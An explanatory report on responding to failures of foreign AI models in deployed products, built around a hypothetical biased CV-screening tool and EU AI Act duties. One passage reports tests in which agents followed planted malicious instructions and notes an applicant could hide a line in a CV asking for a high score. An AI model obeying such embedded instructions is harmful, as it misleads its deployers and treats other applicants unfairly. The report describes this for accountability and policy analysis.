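# Who must respond when a foreign AI model fails inside a local deployment

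## Who is involved when a model fails, and what can each of them do?

Few organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) build all of it themselves. A typical product combines a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, with software that turns it into something customers can buy. The model's developer and the product's seller are often separate companies in different countries. When the product harms someone, the organisation closest to the harm usually did not make the model, and the developer may never hear about the harm. Someone still has to stop the failure, warn others, find the cause and remedy the harm.

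Researchers describe these arrangements as an AI supply chain. A company is "upstream" if it supplies something another company needs for its AI work, and the company receiving it is "downstream". For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026 and found about 9,700 organisations linked in this way. The links form more a network than a line because many companies hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model providers because the search began with 36 of them. Such a search is likely to miss a small software firm that buys access to a model.

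### The parties, and an example

Up to five parties are involved when a model fails. The model provider develops the model and supplies it to others. Some customers get the model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, which runs other companies' models in its own data centres and sells access to them. The system provider builds a product on the model and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its work. The affected person often has no contract with any of the companies upstream and may not know that a model played a part.

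The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to some of these roles, and a company's actions can move it from one role to another. The Act distinguishes three layers, which are model provider, system provider and deployer. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that it barely addresses the cloud platforms in between, although they could be pivotal in monitoring risks and passing on information.

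In a hypothetical case, a recruitment agency in Lyon screens CVs with a tool from a software firm in Munich. The firm built the tool on a US company's model, which it accesses through a cloud service. The model changes without anyone telling the firm or the agency, and the tool begins rejecting applicants with certain names.

For each application, the tool sends the model the CV text and the Munich firm's instructions. The model returns a score, and the tool rejects everyone below a threshold that the firm set months earlier. After the update, the tool still runs normally, but the model gives applicants with certain names slightly lower scores, which pushes borderline applicants below the threshold. The recruiter in Lyon still gets a shortlist of plausible candidates, and it is as long as usual. No single rejection looks wrong, and only a comparison across many applicants would reveal the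 pattern.

### Six tasks

"Responding" to this failure covers six tasks, and each of them needs something different.

- Detect: notice the pattern. This takes knowledge of who got through and who did not, which the agency has, or a test that sends the same CV through the tool under different names.
- Contain: stop further harm, by returning to the earlier version of the model, switching the tool off or handing the screening back to people.
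- Notify: tell the other companies in the chain, any authority that the law names, and other customers with the same fault. This takes a list of who they are.
- Investigate: find the cause. The best evidence is a log of inputs and outputs from before and after the change, plus access to both versions of the model so that someone can run the same CVs through each.
- Repair: change the model, or the software around it, so that the fault does not return.
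- Remedy: find the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected and reconsider or compensate them. Normally only the agency has their files and addresses.

Detection tends to fall to a model's users and investigation to its developer. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of answers from the company's Claude models between August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Users complained, but the company admitted that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the root causes by 12 September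 and closed the incident on 17 September. Only Anthropic could find the causes, and its own privacy controls had made users' reports harder to investigate.

In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for about two months of worse results. This time the cause was three faults in the software around the models, not the models themselves, according to the company's findings as summarised in Willison (2026), *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One fault came from a change shipped on 26 March, which was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and shipped the fixes. Users could hardly have told from outside which layer had failed, and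 even Anthropic, which made both layers, needed weeks to find out. In the Lyon case the layers belong to different companies, and each can reasonably suspect the other.

How the six tasks fall out depends heavily on how the model reaches the Munich firm. There are three common forms of supply.

### A model hosted by its provider

In the simplest arrangement, the Munich firm connects directly to the US company, which runs the model on servers it controls. The firm's software sends each CV through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and gets a score back.

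The US company may then hold a copy of the model's inputs and outputs, but only briefly. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-detection logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. A fault that shows only across many applicants can easily take longer than that to notice, and by then the logs from around the update would normally be gone. For European customers, the logs may contain even less. To store data in OpenAI's European region, a customer must first adopt one of several special retention arrangements, and two of these keep customer content out of the abuse logs almost entirely. A firm that chooses one of these two to protect applicants' privacy also loses evidence an investigator would want. Unless the Munich firm keeps its own logs, there may be no usable record of what the model received and returned.

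Control over versions is divided too. A customer can usually choose a particular version of a model and stay on it, which engineers call pinning. It can also request a name that the provider points to its newest model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models behind the name "chat-latest" on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, each time recommending a specific model for products in regular service. If the Munich firm had used "chat-latest" despite that advice, the model under its tool would have changed three times in about three months after the first release. OpenAI would have published a notice of each change, but the agency in Lyon would have had no reason to read it.

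Pinning reduces this risk but does not remove it. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI fixed a small bug in the way GPT-5.4 processed images, kept the model's name, and told customers that no action was required. The fix was probably an improvement for nearly everyone, but a harmful change could be made in the same way. Rolling back works only while the provider still runs the old version. OpenAI removed its image models DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from the API on 12 May 2026, and after such a removal customers cannot return to the old model or run it beside the new one to see what changed.

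Every company in this chain can stop the failure, but with very different amounts of disruption. The agency can stop using the tool within minutes and read CVs by hand. The Munich firm can disable the tool for all its clients. The US company can withdraw the model, but that would also cut off customers for whom it works well, and one complaint about CV scores is unlikely to persuade it. Its contracts probably let it decide. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observe that AI service providers reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel their services at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens when those services are used.

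Only the US company can retrain the model. The Munich firm can often work around the fault sooner, for instance by deleting names from CVs before it sends them. This only partly fixes the problem, because a school, a language or a membership can reveal much of the same information as a name. The US company can write to warn all its direct customers, but it has no address for the agency in Lyon. The Munich firm can warn all its client agencies.

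### A model resold by a cloud service

In the original example, the Munich firm buys access from a cloud service. This arrangement is becoming more common. OpenAI's models, for instance, became available on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for reselling models, on 1 June 2026. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the firm building the product then has a contract with the cloud company and may have none with the model provider. If the Munich firm wants the model provider's help, it may only be able to ask the reseller.

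The reseller also changes who can see the evidence. AWS runs each provider's models in separate accounts that the provider cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Customers can log full requests and responses in their own storage, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that logging is off by default. If the Munich firm never turned logging on, keeps no records of its own, and uses a model that AWS offers without data retention, nobody upstream of the agency has a record of the scores.

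For Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* instead requires customers to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have its staff review them where necessary. AWS does not pass them to Anthropic. Before this arrangement, AWS had described a setting that let Bedrock share customers' data with model providers, and had made it a condition of access to certain models. The security research firm Securosis objected that regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because model providers never saw their data. AWS now calls the setting a legacy one and says that it shares no content with providers. This gives applicants in Lyon some privacy, but it also means that the model provider's engineers, who are best placed to explain an odd score, cannot see the CVs that produced it unless the Munich firm sends them examples.

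Customers pin a model version by choosing among the options the reseller offers. Microsoft has offered Azure customers three policies: move automatically to each new default version, move only when the current version expires, or never move, in which case the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the version. An engineer in Munich may have picked the automatic setting when installing the model. The resulting change would look unannounced to the agency, even if Microsoft had announced it. In its Azure service for US government customers, Microsoft emails retirement notices to the subscription's owners and contributors and posts service alerts. In the example, a similar notice would go to the firm in Munich, and the agency would receive it only if the firm passed it on.

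The reseller can also shut off a model itself. Once a model is retired, Microsoft returns an error for every request to it. Snowflake, a US data company that also resells models, announced that it would stop offering Claude Opus 4 on 1 May 2026, and warned in its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that requests naming the model would fail from then on. A reseller can therefore contain a fault for all its customers on the platform. It can also warn them, since it knows who they are, while the model provider may know only the reseller.

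Outsiders cannot easily judge how much control a model provider keeps over a resold model. AWS says that providers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run, while Anthropic says it serves Claude on several kinds of hardware, through channels that include Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers discussing the 2025 bugs commented on how hard it is to run one service across three hardware platforms. A strange score could come from the model, the software that runs it or the reseller's settings, and the Munich firm would see the same number in each case.

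### Downloaded open weights

The third form of supply is the open-weight model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download them and run the model without contacting the developer. In this version of the Lyon case, the Munich firm runs the model on its own servers.

The Munich firm then has complete control over which version it runs. The model file stays the same until someone replaces it, so the US company could not have caused the failure with a silent update. Either the Munich firm installed a newer version without testing it well enough, or the flaw was there from the start. The firm holds whatever logs exist, can keep the old version for as long as it likes, and can run the old and new versions side by side. It can also retrain its copy if it has the skill and the computing power, though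 small software firms often have neither.

This independence also means that there may be no upstream party able to act. A downloaded copy needs no connection to its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. The developer can delete the file from its website, but existing copies, including any that other people have reposted, will keep working. It can publish a corrected version, but each user has to hear about the new file and choose to install it. A firm that has fine-tuned its copy, meaning trained it further on its own data, has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests on the corrected version. The developer also has no list of customers to warn, because download counts don't identify the products built on the model. It may have no contract that obliges it to help, and it may have moved on to other models or closed down.

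Who can shut off an open-weight model depends on who runs it. Snowflake planned to withdraw two of OpenAI's open-weight models on the same date as Claude Opus 4. Its customers would lose access to them, but anyone who had downloaded the files could keep using them. A cloud company can therefore shut off an open-weight model it rents to customers, though the developer still cannot.

Some well-known products already rely on foreign open-weight models. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the US company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company was relying heavily on Qwen, a model family from China's Alibaba, for customer service. In March 2026 the US company Cursor acknowledged that its coding model Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It did so after a user spotted Kimi's name in a model identifier. Until then, Cursor's customers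 had no obvious way to know that a flaw in Kimi might affect them.

Testers have measured such flaws in models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared them with leading American models. It found that software agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The US government was comparing American models with a Chinese rival's, which is a reason to want the study repeated elsewhere. A screening tool faces a version of this problem when an applicant hides a line in a CV asking for a high score. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the original DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases under neutral prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was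 for an industrial control system in Tibet. That result concerns programming and is not direct evidence about hiring, but the mechanism is close to the one in Lyon, where a detail that should make no difference changes the quality of the output. DeepSeek has since released newer models, but this does not change the copies of the old ones that people have already downloaded.

The table shows who can do what under each form of supply. Under all of them, the agency in Lyon has its own record of who was rejected. "Logs" means records of the model's inputs and outputs.

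| | Hosted by the model provider | Resold by a cloud service | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | Model provider, for a limited time and depending on privacy settings; system provider, if it keeps its own | System provider, if it turned logging on; reseller, for some models | System provider, if it keeps them |
| Who can pin or roll back a version? | System provider, among versions the model provider still runs | System provider, among versions the reseller still offers | System provider, as long as it keeps the file |
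| Who can switch the model off? | Model provider for everyone; system provider for its product; deployer for itself | Reseller for its own customers; system provider for its product; deployer for itself | System provider for its product; deployer for itself |
| Who can reach other affected customers? | Model provider reaches its direct customers; system provider reaches its deployers | Reseller reaches users of the model on its platform; system provider reaches its deployers | System provider reaches its deployers; nobody has a full list of other users |
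| Who can change the model itself? | Model provider | Model provider, usually with the reseller's help | System provider, for its own copy |
| Who can reach the rejected applicants? | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

### The accountability horizon

The table describes what each party could do if it knew that something was wrong, but often it does not know. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes.

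The agency in Lyon knows about the company in Munich and perhaps the name of a model from a sales brochure. It does not know which version the tool uses or that it changed last Tuesday. The US company sees a cloud service with heavy traffic and has no reason to think of job applicants. Schnurr notes that a product's maker may be unable to identify all its upstream suppliers, and that a supplier may not realise its model has ended up in a sensitive use such as hiring.

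Even if the companies knew each other's names, each could still change the model's behaviour in ways the others cannot see. One way is through the system prompt, a standing instruction that a company places ahead of the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but sees only that one, and that the combined prompts can significantly change what the model does. Suppose the Munich firm's prompt asks for candidates who "communicate clearly" and the agency has added a line about "fit with local clients". Neither line mentions candidates' names. The two lines did no visible harm with the old version of the model, but they lower certain scores with the new one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that a risk can arise from the interaction of several companies' components, with no single decision behind it,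 and so appear only once the system is in use. Companies also tend not to share what they know about their own components, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality.

This weakens testing before a failure as well as investigation after it. The US company can run general tests for bias against names, but it cannot test its model with the Munich firm's instructions and threshold, because it has never seen them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold once someone combines them. A bias in an upstream service passes into every application that relies on it. Downstream customers may not notice the bias until the system does something unexpected, and may then struggle to work out where in the chain the problem arose or what they can do about it. They also have little leverage, because a customer may depend on the provider for the core of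 its product but account for only a small share of the provider's revenue.

According to a review of the paper on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, most proposed rules assume that some party has the power to control the system, but often no single entity can legitimately answer for the result. That may be right for the harm as a whole, but it is less persuasive for individual tasks. In each version of the Lyon case, somebody can stop the tool and somebody can contact the applicants. The harder problem is getting word of the fault to the company that can act on it. Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account, but they argue that finding it has become much more difficult.

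Companies can see somewhat further along the supply chain if they collect and share more information. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that model providers could ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks must, and that technical tools could track data as it moves between companies. They add that identity checks and monitoring by providers would let them see only a step or two further. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer has to request. Suppliers need to send news of updates unprompted, because a customer cannot ask about a change it has not heard of, but they then have to maintain a way to reach everyone downstream who needs to know. In the Lyon case, a notice would have to pass from the US company to the cloud service, then to the Munich firm, then to the agency, and somebody at each stage would have to see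 why it mattered to the next recipient. If the US company described its update as a small improvement in reading documents, the Munich firm would have had little reason to retest its tool on names.

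## Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act, and when does that change?

The AI Act makes the provider of an AI system responsible for most of the response to a failure. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. According to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, make sure that it keeps logs and that people can oversee it, register it in an EU database and give deployers instructions. The provider must also keep reviewing how the system performs in use, so that it can correct faults, and has the main duty to report serious incidents.

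In the Lyon example, the provider is the Munich firm. The Act's definition also covers a company that has a system developed for it, or that puts one to use under its own name, whether or not it charges. The US company has fewer duties because it supplies only a model, which is not an AI system under the Act without other parts, such as a user interface. It must document its model, tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model is powerful enough to count as having systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires it to test how the Munich firm's tool treats applicants.

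These are only starting positions. A company can become the provider of a system that it did not build, sometimes without noticing.

### Companies outside the EU

Article 2 of the Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, shows the article with the 2026 changes marked). It also covers deployers in the EU, as well as providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If the Munich firm moved to Toronto and kept selling to French agencies, it would still be the provider. If the agency were in Geneva and sent its shortlists to an employer in Lyon, it would still be a deployer under the Act. Whether an authority can enforce these duties against a company with no office in the EU is a separate problem.

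A model can also reach the EU indirectly. Suppose the US company supplies its model only to the firm in Toronto, which builds the CV tool and sells it in France. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats the model as on the EU market once the tool is. The US company is then the model provider, even if it never dealt with a European customer. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, including the use of its model in products sold there. If the Toronto firm sells the tool in France anyway, the Commission regards that firm as the provider of both the tool and the model, so it would have to document a model it did not train.

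The Act exempts developers of some open-weight models from supplying documentation to firms that build on them and from appointing a representative in the EU. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model freely, the developer makes no money from it, and the model poses no systemic risk. A Munich firm that downloads such a model still has all the duties of a system provider, but it gets less information to help it meet them.

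### Rebranding or modifying a high-risk system

Article 25(1) describes three ways a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* has the current wording.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider is to put its own name on the system. If the agency resold the Munich tool to other recruiters under its own brand, it would become the provider even though the software stayed the same. The two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract, but the article mentions this option only for rebranding.

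A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification. The retailer might instead make a smaller change, such as extending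 the tool to all its vacancies, retraining it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the cut-off score through the vendor's settings page. Any of these could change who gets an interview, but Schnurr leaves open which would make the retailer a provider.

In another of Schnurr's cases, which is close to the failure in Lyon, the vendor replaces the model inside its tool with a newer version and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor has nothing more to do if its assessment already covered such updates. Otherwise, the tool may count as a new system that needs a new assessment. The vendor remains the provider either way, and it can save itself work later by describing the changes it expects in broad terms at the start.

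In Lyon, however, the US company changed the model and the Munich firm did not know. Article 25 has no specific rule for this. The Munich firm probably remains the provider, although its tool no longer matches its own assessment. The article's phrase "other third-party" is wide enough to include a model supplier, but it would be odd if the US company became the provider of every high-risk product whose behaviour shifts after an update, including products it has never heard of.

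Updating one AI system can also cause problems in another that nobody has modified. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients may make the alarms less reliable. The scoring system's provider planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification, and the alarm system's provider changed nothing. Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between these companies and the hospital that connected their products.

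### Turning a chatbot into a recruitment tool

Suppose now that the agency has no recruitment software. A recruiter pastes 200 CVs and a job description into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. The agency may have become the provider of a high-risk system even though it built nothing and changed no code, because the third route in Article 25(1) applies to anyone who turns a system not classified as high-risk into a high-risk one by changing its purpose.

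Who counts as the provider depends on whose intentions determine the system's purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its purpose by deciding what to do with it, and so may take on a provider's obligations. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), from the law firm CMS, gives a similar example in which a company using Copilot changes role by giving it a high-risk purpose.

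The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a company presents its system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A chatbot marketed this way is therefore already a high-risk system, and its maker is the provider. A recruitment agency that uses it to rank CVs has not changed its intended purpose, so the agency is only a deployer. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help the chatbot's maker if its advertising shows recruiters ranking candidates.

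The Commission's reading fits the definition better, because the definition refers to what the provider has written, not what a customer wants. But the reading comes from draft guidelines, and even the final version will not bind the courts. In May 2026 the Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should cover such cases.

What the recruiter asks for also matters, because a system that only does preparatory work for a human decision can fall outside the high-risk category. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft treats pointing a person to relevant data as preparatory, but not giving a specific recommendation or evaluation. Asking for the ten best candidates is clearly an evaluation, but many real uses are harder to classify. Schnurr imagines HR staff who rank candidates themselves but have a chatbot summarise the CVs, and some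 who also ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If such limited uses were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate rules.

The third route works worst when nobody decides on the new purpose. Over several months, staff may move from asking for summaries to asking for comparisons and then rankings. An agentic chatbot, which can plan and use other software by itself, may start sorting applications as one step in a larger task. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to such systems because it depends on someone having chosen to use them in a high-risk area.

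### What the first provider still owes

When someone else becomes the provider through any of these routes, Article 25(2) releases the first provider from that role only for that specific system. A chatbot company would no longer be the provider of the agency's CV-ranking system, but it would still be the provider of the chatbot that everyone else uses.

It must still help the new provider to comply. The Act already required close cooperation, necessary information and reasonable technical access. Writing before publication of the final amendments, Schnurr complained that the scope of this help was undefined. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added a list of what the help includes where it is relevant:

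- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including access for testing and validation.

This could help the agency after a failure. If it suspected that the chatbot scored applicants differently because of their names, it could ask the company whether it already knew of such a problem and request access to run its own comparison. But the article sets no deadline for an answer, and it protects trade secrets. The company may also not know that there is a new provider to help, since the Act, as Schnurr reads it, does not directly require the new provider to tell the old one.

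The Munich firm can claim this help from the earlier provider under Article 25(2) if it turned an existing AI system, such as a finished chat service, into its CV tool. If it built the tool on a bare model, there was no earlier system, so the firm has to rely on the written agreement with its supplier that Article 25(4) requires.

However, the first provider owes no cooperation if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception suits a chatbot company but not the Munich firm, whose tool is already high-risk. It is also badly drafted, because read literally it cancels the Act's whole paragraph, including the part that releases the first provider from its role. But it mentions only cooperation and documentation, so lawmakers probably meant to remove only those duties.

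Suppose the chatbot company rules out recruitment in its terms, help pages and advertising, but the agency uses the chatbot to rank CVs anyway. The agency becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, and the company owes it nothing under Article 25(2). If the rankings turn out to be biased, the agency can stop using the chatbot and reconsider the applicants, but it cannot examine or repair the model. Article 25(2) also gives it no right to ask whether the company had seen the same bias before.

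The exception is easy to defend as between the two companies, because the agency broke the terms and a company should not have to support a use it forbade. But the applicants, who broke no terms, are worse off if the only party with a duty to investigate lacks the means. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes allocating duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The agency benefits from the rankings and can foresee how it will use them, but it has little control over the model and little capability to test it. A narrower exception that still required the company to disclose failure modes it already knew of would place little burden on the company and could spare applicants some harm.

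Under the exception and the Commission's draft on classification, the cooperation duty applies to few general-purpose chatbots. If the company does not exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot is high-risk and the company remains the provider, so there is no new provider to help. If it consistently excludes them, the agency becomes the provider, but the same exclusion will probably free the company from the duty to help. The duty mainly covers products in between, such as a writing assistant sold only for marketing copy, whose maker did not forbid its use in recruitment.

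It is unsettled how clearly a company must exclude high-risk uses. Schnurr asks what form the exclusion should take, where a company should put it and whether technical safeguards must support it. Schnurr also points out that Article 25(4) contains no matching exception, so a company that has excluded high-risk uses might still have to provide assistance as a component supplier.

### When fine-tuning makes a new model provider

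The Munich firm is already the provider of the tool. If it fine-tunes the US company's model on old CVs and hiring decisions, it might also become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

The Act does not state when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission has supplied a test. The company becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations performed).

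Few firms come near this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a model of fixed size, a third of the computation means about a third of the data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the Munich firm would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. A million CVs of 1,000 tokens each contain 1 billion tokens, so one pass through them would provide only 1/5,000 of that amount.

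If the modifying company doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. This can be much stricter than the normal test. Suppose a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A firm that knew this could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its modification. If the original developer kept the figure secret and the firm couldn't estimate it, the firm would reach the limit at one-sixtieth of that amount.

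A firm above the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties. It may also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the weights may stay under the original provider's control, and the Commission considers that control an important factor.

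The test is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training, not its effect. Fine-tuning on a small set of biased hiring decisions could make a model mark down certain applicants while staying well below the threshold. The rules for systems partly fill this gap, since Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that can alter a high-risk system's risks. If the agency fine-tuned the Munich firm's tool, it could therefore become the tool's provider through substantial modification, while the US company remained the model's provider.

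The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third criterion. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's own page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. The Commission has warned that its approach may change as companies use more computation to modify models. Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, these guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

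### When the rules apply

If the Lyon tool failed today, in December 2026, the US company would be the only one of the three with provider duties in force. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

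The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

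The later date covers products such as toys and medical devices. The manufacturer of such a product counts as the provider of an AI safety component if it sells the component with the product under its own name. If product law already gives equal protection, the amended Act lets the Commission limit some duties for these products, including those in Article 25. The Omnibus moved machinery out of this group, and the Commission must write AI requirements into the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

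Systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, though Mayer Brown finds it unclear how the postponement affects them. The exemption for older systems gives firms a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible. But a firm that relies on someone else's model cannot always prevent changes. If a model update counts as a significant change in the design of the CV tool, the Munich firm could come under the high-risk rules without having made or noticed the change.

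## Who must report a serious incident in the EU, to whom and by when?

The AI Act gives reporting duties to three parties. A deployer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities. The provider must send the authorities a formal report within a fixed number of days. A company whose model poses systemic risk must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Only the model company's duty is in force. The other two will in practice start with the postponed high-risk rules.

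A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Lyon failure injured nobody and damaged nothing, so it could count as a serious incident only if it breached the rules that protect fundamental rights.

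The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) gives the similar example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But the Commission also proposes to count only breaches that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale, a limit that is not in the Act's definition. The tool in Lyon lowers scores slightly and affects only borderline applicants. The agency may find a dozen doubtful rejections, while the Munich firm, with results from all its clients, might find hundreds. The agency may therefore be unable to tell whether the incident is serious enough to report.

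### What the deployer must do first

Article 26(5) sets out the deployer's duties (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the agency has reason to think that using the tool according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool. It must also, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that enforces the Act for AI systems.

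Once the agency has identified a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article does not repeat the duty to suspend use here, but an agency that has found a serious incident will nearly always have reason to suspect a continuing risk. The agency must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. In the Lyon case, the Munich firm or its cloud service probably holds the most useful logs.

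If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties under Article 73 apply to the deployer instead. The Commission's draft defines "immediately" as within 24 hours and counts a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

The draft makes no exception for weekends, so a recruiter who emailed Munich at 5 p.m. on a Friday and got no answer could become responsible for the formal report by 5 p.m. on Saturday. That would be a heavy burden for the agency, which would have to describe a system it did not build and investigate a model it cannot access. The draft also leaves open whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer, and whether the duty returns to the provider if it replies on Monday. The rule makes more sense when the provider has closed down or ignores complaints from abroad, because without it nobody would have to make the report.

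These 24-hour limits are still proposals. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came later and still has gaps, including one where further grounds for treating a provider as unreachable should go. Consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. After the Omnibus changed the timetable, Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

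### The provider's deadlines

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of each member state where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* has the wording as of 27 July 2026. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, whether or not it has found the cause:

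- 15 days for most serious incidents;
- 10 days if someone has died, with an immediate duty to report as soon as the provider suspects that the system caused the death;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means one that harms people in several member states.

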